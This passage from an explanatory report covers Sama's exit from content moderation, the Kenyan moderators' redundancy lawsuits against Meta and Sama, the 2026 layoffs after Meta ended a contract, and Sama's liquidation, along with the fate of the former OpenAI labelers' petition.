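- an amendment to the occupational health law to recognize exposure to harmful content as a hazard of the job

OpenAI replied with its general statement about humane and willing annotation, and ITWeb Africa noted that it did not address the specific claims about mental illness. Sama told the Guardian that it agreed with calls for fair employment and believed it "would already be compliant" with any new rules. Nobody could test that claim, because parliament had not drafted any rules. Fairwork's first assessment, from about the same time, gave reason to doubt it, having found that Sama appeared to meet none of Fairwork's principles. Sama had also left content moderation by then, so a law on harmful content might have had little effect on it.

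There is no sign that parliament took up the petition. When Wangari wrote about it ten months later, she reported only that the workers had filed it. Musa Nyandusi, an official at the Ministry of Labour, told her that the government had recognized loopholes in its occupational safety and health policy, but he mentioned no planned change.

The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions presented between November 2022 and 20 August 2026. None is from the Sama workers, and none concerns OpenAI or the outsourcing of technology work. The Speaker or another member usually presents a petition to the House, which then sends it to a committee. The absence of the workers' petition from the tracker is therefore strong evidence that it did not reach the committee they had asked to investigate. The evidence is not conclusive, because the numbering for 2023 has gaps,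 including 37 to 39 and 42, close to the numbers of petitions presented that August.

Parliament did act on another technology petition from that period. A petition to ban TikTok reached the House on 15 August 2023, five weeks after the workers filed theirs. The committee reported on it in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026. Litigation may have been an obstacle for the Sama workers. In a parliamentary record on Mzalendo, a site that publishes Kenyan debates, the Speaker accepts a petition on robotics only after establishing that no court is considering the same matters. Former Facebook moderators were already suing Sama and Meta over similar working conditions. But the four petitioners had not sued over the OpenAI project, and no official has given litigation as the reason.

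Lawmakers have since considered a bill that would protect international firms from being sued for violating workers' rights or human rights, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. Thirty-five tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court. They said the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*. Parliament was still considering the bill when Fairwork published its 2025 report on Sama.

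## Why did Sama leave content moderation, and what happened to its staff?

Sama announced on 10 January 2023 that it was leaving content moderation, eight days before TIME published its report on the OpenAI project and almost a year after Sama had cancelled that project. The published report therefore can't have caused the exit, though Sama may have known that it was coming. The people who lost their jobs were mainly Facebook moderators. The OpenAI teams had stopped labeling in March 2022, and Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya left Sama in late 2022.

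### What Sama announced

In its statement to TIME, Sama blamed its exit on the "current economic climate" and said it wanted to be the leading provider of computer vision annotation, the labeling of images and video. It would drop work that did not fit this aim, including content moderation and natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The exit would also end the line of business that had produced its OpenAI contracts, which were for labeling text.

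The cuts affected about 3% of Sama's staff, or some 200 people according to Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa*, and the work was to end in March. Sama promised severance pay to everyone affected but did not disclose how much. It told TIME that they would all also get "well-being support" for 12 months after their last day, but in the announcement quoted by Hypertext (2023), Gonzalez promised this support only to employees "engaged in content moderation".

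Sama did not dismiss its whole workforce or close its Nairobi office, contrary to some later accounts. If 200 people were 3% of the staff, Sama had roughly 6,700 employees and kept about 6,500 of them. A Financial Times report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2023) describes the closure of Meta's East African moderation "hub", which may be the source of the confusion. The same report states that Meta would keep 1,500 Sama staff on data labeling. Three years later, Sama still had well over a thousand people in Nairobi.

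The number of layoffs is less certain. CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages* reports 260 layoffs in April 2023. Sama may have underestimated the number in January, or the higher figure may include people who weren't moderators.

The Financial Times reported that the job cuts would also leave several staff without permits to work in Kenya. Having to leave the country would have made it harder for them to pursue a case in a Kenyan court.

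### Business decision or retaliation?

Sama's contract to moderate for Facebook was worth $3.9 million in 2022, according to internal documents that TIME reviewed. That is about $19,500 for each of 200 moderators. Some moderators later said they had earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is about $5,000 a year, so the contract seems to have brought in roughly four times what Sama paid the moderators. Sama also had to pay for managers, premises and counsellors, so its profit is unknown, but wages alone probably did not make the work unaffordable.

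Another reason the economic climate is a weak explanation is that Meta still needed the work done. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports that Majorel, an outsourcing firm based in Luxembourg, was already recruiting moderators in Kenya to take over when Sama announced the layoffs. Sama's wish to concentrate on computer vision is a more convincing explanation, because Sama also dropped its text work, which had nothing to do with Facebook.

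Foxglove, which was supporting Daniel Motaung's lawsuit against Meta and Sama, didn't accept either reason. Its co-director, Cori Crider, told TIME that Meta had decided to "ax the Sama contract" just as moderators were organizing for better conditions, and was hiding behind a different outsourcing firm. Crider said workers had reported that Majorel offered about half of Sama's base pay and no proper mental health support. This account was secondhand, and Majorel did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

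Meta replied that it respected "Sama's decision to exit" and would work with its partners to keep its reviewing capacity unaffected. It did not respond when TIME asked whether Majorel was the replacement. Meta and Sama both attributed the decision to Sama, while Foxglove attributed it to Meta. Majorel's early recruitment doesn't show which firm ended the contract, since Meta would have needed a replacement either way. Messages between Meta and Sama from late 2022 would be much better evidence.

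The moderators went further than Foxglove, alleging that the redundancies were punishment for organizing and complaining, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, a timeline of their case, none of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview. That would be surprising if Majorel was choosing on experience, because they had been doing the job. It is consistent with a blacklist, but it doesn't show who ordered one.

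Sama had a motive for leaving that neither side emphasized. The Facebook work had led to a damaging magazine investigation, a constitutional lawsuit and the loss of at least one other client, yet it employed only about 3% of Sama's staff. A firm in that position might well give up the work without intending to punish anyone, although the effect on the moderators would be the same.

Gonzalez came close to this explanation in August 2023, when she told the BBC that, with hindsight, Sama should not have taken on the Facebook work. Her statement was about Facebook, not the OpenAI contracts. Sama was following Cognizant, a larger outsourcing company, in leaving content moderation, according to the subtitle of Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away*.

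### The redundancy case

In March 2023, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. Another 133 joined them in April, according to the appeal judgment published by Kenya Law (2024), but press reports give totals between 184 and 187. None of the claims was about OpenAI. Motaung's lawsuit, filed in 2022, continued separately.

In part of the case, the moderators said that Sama had never issued a proper redundancy notice. Sama replied in a blog post that month that it had followed Kenyan law "in every aspect" and was not withholding any pay it owed. It said it had told staff at a meeting in January, then sent an email and a notification letter, and then held consultation sessions. According to The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, the court also heard that Sama had issued a blanket redundancy notice on 10 March. These accounts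 are compatible if Sama told staff in January that their jobs would end but did not give the formal notice the law requires until March, or gave it in the wrong form.

The moderators won the early rulings. On 21 March the court suspended the redundancies until it could consider the case. On 20 April, in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023), Judge Mathews Nduma upheld that order and rejected Meta's argument that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. By then the group had quickly grown to 183 petitioners. Njanja (2023) reported in *Meta content review partner Sama told by court to pay moderator* that in May, after moderators had picketed Sama's headquarters, the court ordered the firm to pay April salaries to the moderators it had not paid.

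The broadest order came on 2 June 2023, when Judge Byram Ongaya suspended the redundancies until the case ended, according to Nation's *Meta blocked from firing content moderators*. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) reports that he also found Facebook to be the moderators' "true employer". He required Meta to provide psychological care and ordered Meta and Sama to pay the costs of the application, according to a legal summary by Mc Laughlin (2023). If the employment finding survived, a technology company could no longer avoid an employer's duties just by hiring through an outsourcing firm. But the ruling was interim, and the judge made it before any trial of the facts.

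The court orders helped the moderators less than they had seemed likely to. CorpWatch reports that Sama said it had no work for them and refused to pay. Meta and the moderators agreed to mediation in August 2023, but the talks collapsed in October, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. The moderators then asked the court to find Meta in contempt for not paying their wages. Judge Nduma refused in December, holding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order and had done what it thought was lawful, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). He did not decide whether the redundancies were legal, and DW's *Kenya* reports that the moderators had 45 days to amend their contempt application.

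On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta could face trial in Kenya. James Irungu, one of the moderators, called this "a significant victory". The ruling came eighteen months after the case began and concerned jurisdiction, so the court still had to hear the claims. The Court of Appeal also decided three appeals against Ongaya's ruling that day, in a separate judgment published by Kenya Law (2024). Reports that cite only the June 2023 ruling for the claim that Facebook is the "true employer" are therefore out of date.

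The moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. That total is more than $8 million each and about 400 times the 2022 value of Sama's Facebook contract, so the moderators could only have hoped to recover it from Meta.

The labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026, which delayed the trial again. According to a news summary listed in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, the court ruled in favor of 187 former moderators. It is unclear whether this was the postponed ruling or an earlier one, or whether the court awarded any money, so the summary is weak evidence that the case is over. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a new lawsuit in which another 30 former workers are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or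 120 million each. One of them, under a code name, accuses the two companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not obey.

### The layoffs of April 2026

Sama still depended on Meta after it left content moderation. On 16 April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, more than five times the number in 2023, because Meta had ended a major contract. Sama said it had tried to keep the work and that most of the affected staff worked on that program, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operation, described the loss as normal in an industry where "client programs evolve".

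Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta, and these workers were labeling data for Meta's AI systems, according to the Associated Press story carried by WHIO, though some reports call them moderators too. Sama had chosen in 2023 to concentrate on this kind of work. The material included content recorded on Meta's own devices, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The computer vision work that Sama moved to after leaving moderation could also be disturbing. In February 2026, workers said they had reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed nudity, sex and people using the bathroom, and that some of the people filmed did not know they were being recorded. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the reports led to lawsuits and regulatory inquiries before Meta paused the work and then ended the contract.

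Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, according to AI Directory, while Sama described the end of the contract as an ordinary change of client program. HapaKenya (2026) suggests that the timing points to legal and regulatory pressure. The order of events supports this more strongly than it did in 2023, because Meta first paused the work that the workers had described and then ended the contract. It remains unclear whether Meta objected to how Sama had handled the footage or to its workers talking about it.

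Sama offered the workers counselling and help finding new jobs. It planned to continue annotating data and evaluating AI models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

### The liquidation

That plan lasted less than seven months. On 9 November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. The report was based on a letter to creditors that TIME had reviewed.

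Lawsuits are a plausible cause, since Sama had been defending itself in Kenya since 2022 and the claims against it were still growing. But Sama had reason to blame outsiders when writing to its creditors, and losing the Meta contract, which had supported a large part of the Nairobi office, must have mattered too. Sama failed less than a year after losing that contract, having survived nearly four years of litigation before then.

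The explanation also matters in the dispute over the bill that would limit lawsuits against international companies. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the tech workers challenging the bill say parliament's Majority Leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless it passed. Supporters of the bill could now point to Sama as a firm that litigation destroyed, though the workers could answer that Sama lost its largest known contract in Nairobi because its client left.

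Liquidation makes winning less valuable for the people suing Sama, because workers who win damages from an insolvent company usually have to share whatever is left with its other creditors. The outcome also depends on which company is being liquidated. The defendant in the redundancy case is the Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, and the parent company's assets may not be available to pay the subsidiary's debts. Either way, it becomes more important whether Meta was the moderators' employer, because Meta can still pay damages.

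The former OpenAI labelers are in a weaker position. The four petitioners did not sue over the project, so they have no court claim that could pass from Sama to OpenAI. A liquidation of Sama could also scatter the payroll, counselling and contract records that would help settle their dispute with the company.

TCA does not appear to have responded publicly to the liquidation. The most prominent Kenyan demands that month came from The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology companies in Africa. Ngugi (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, that the organization had called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies involved and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argued that the present system leaves workers pursuing the contractor instead of the company that benefits from their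 work. Nabiswa writes in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability.
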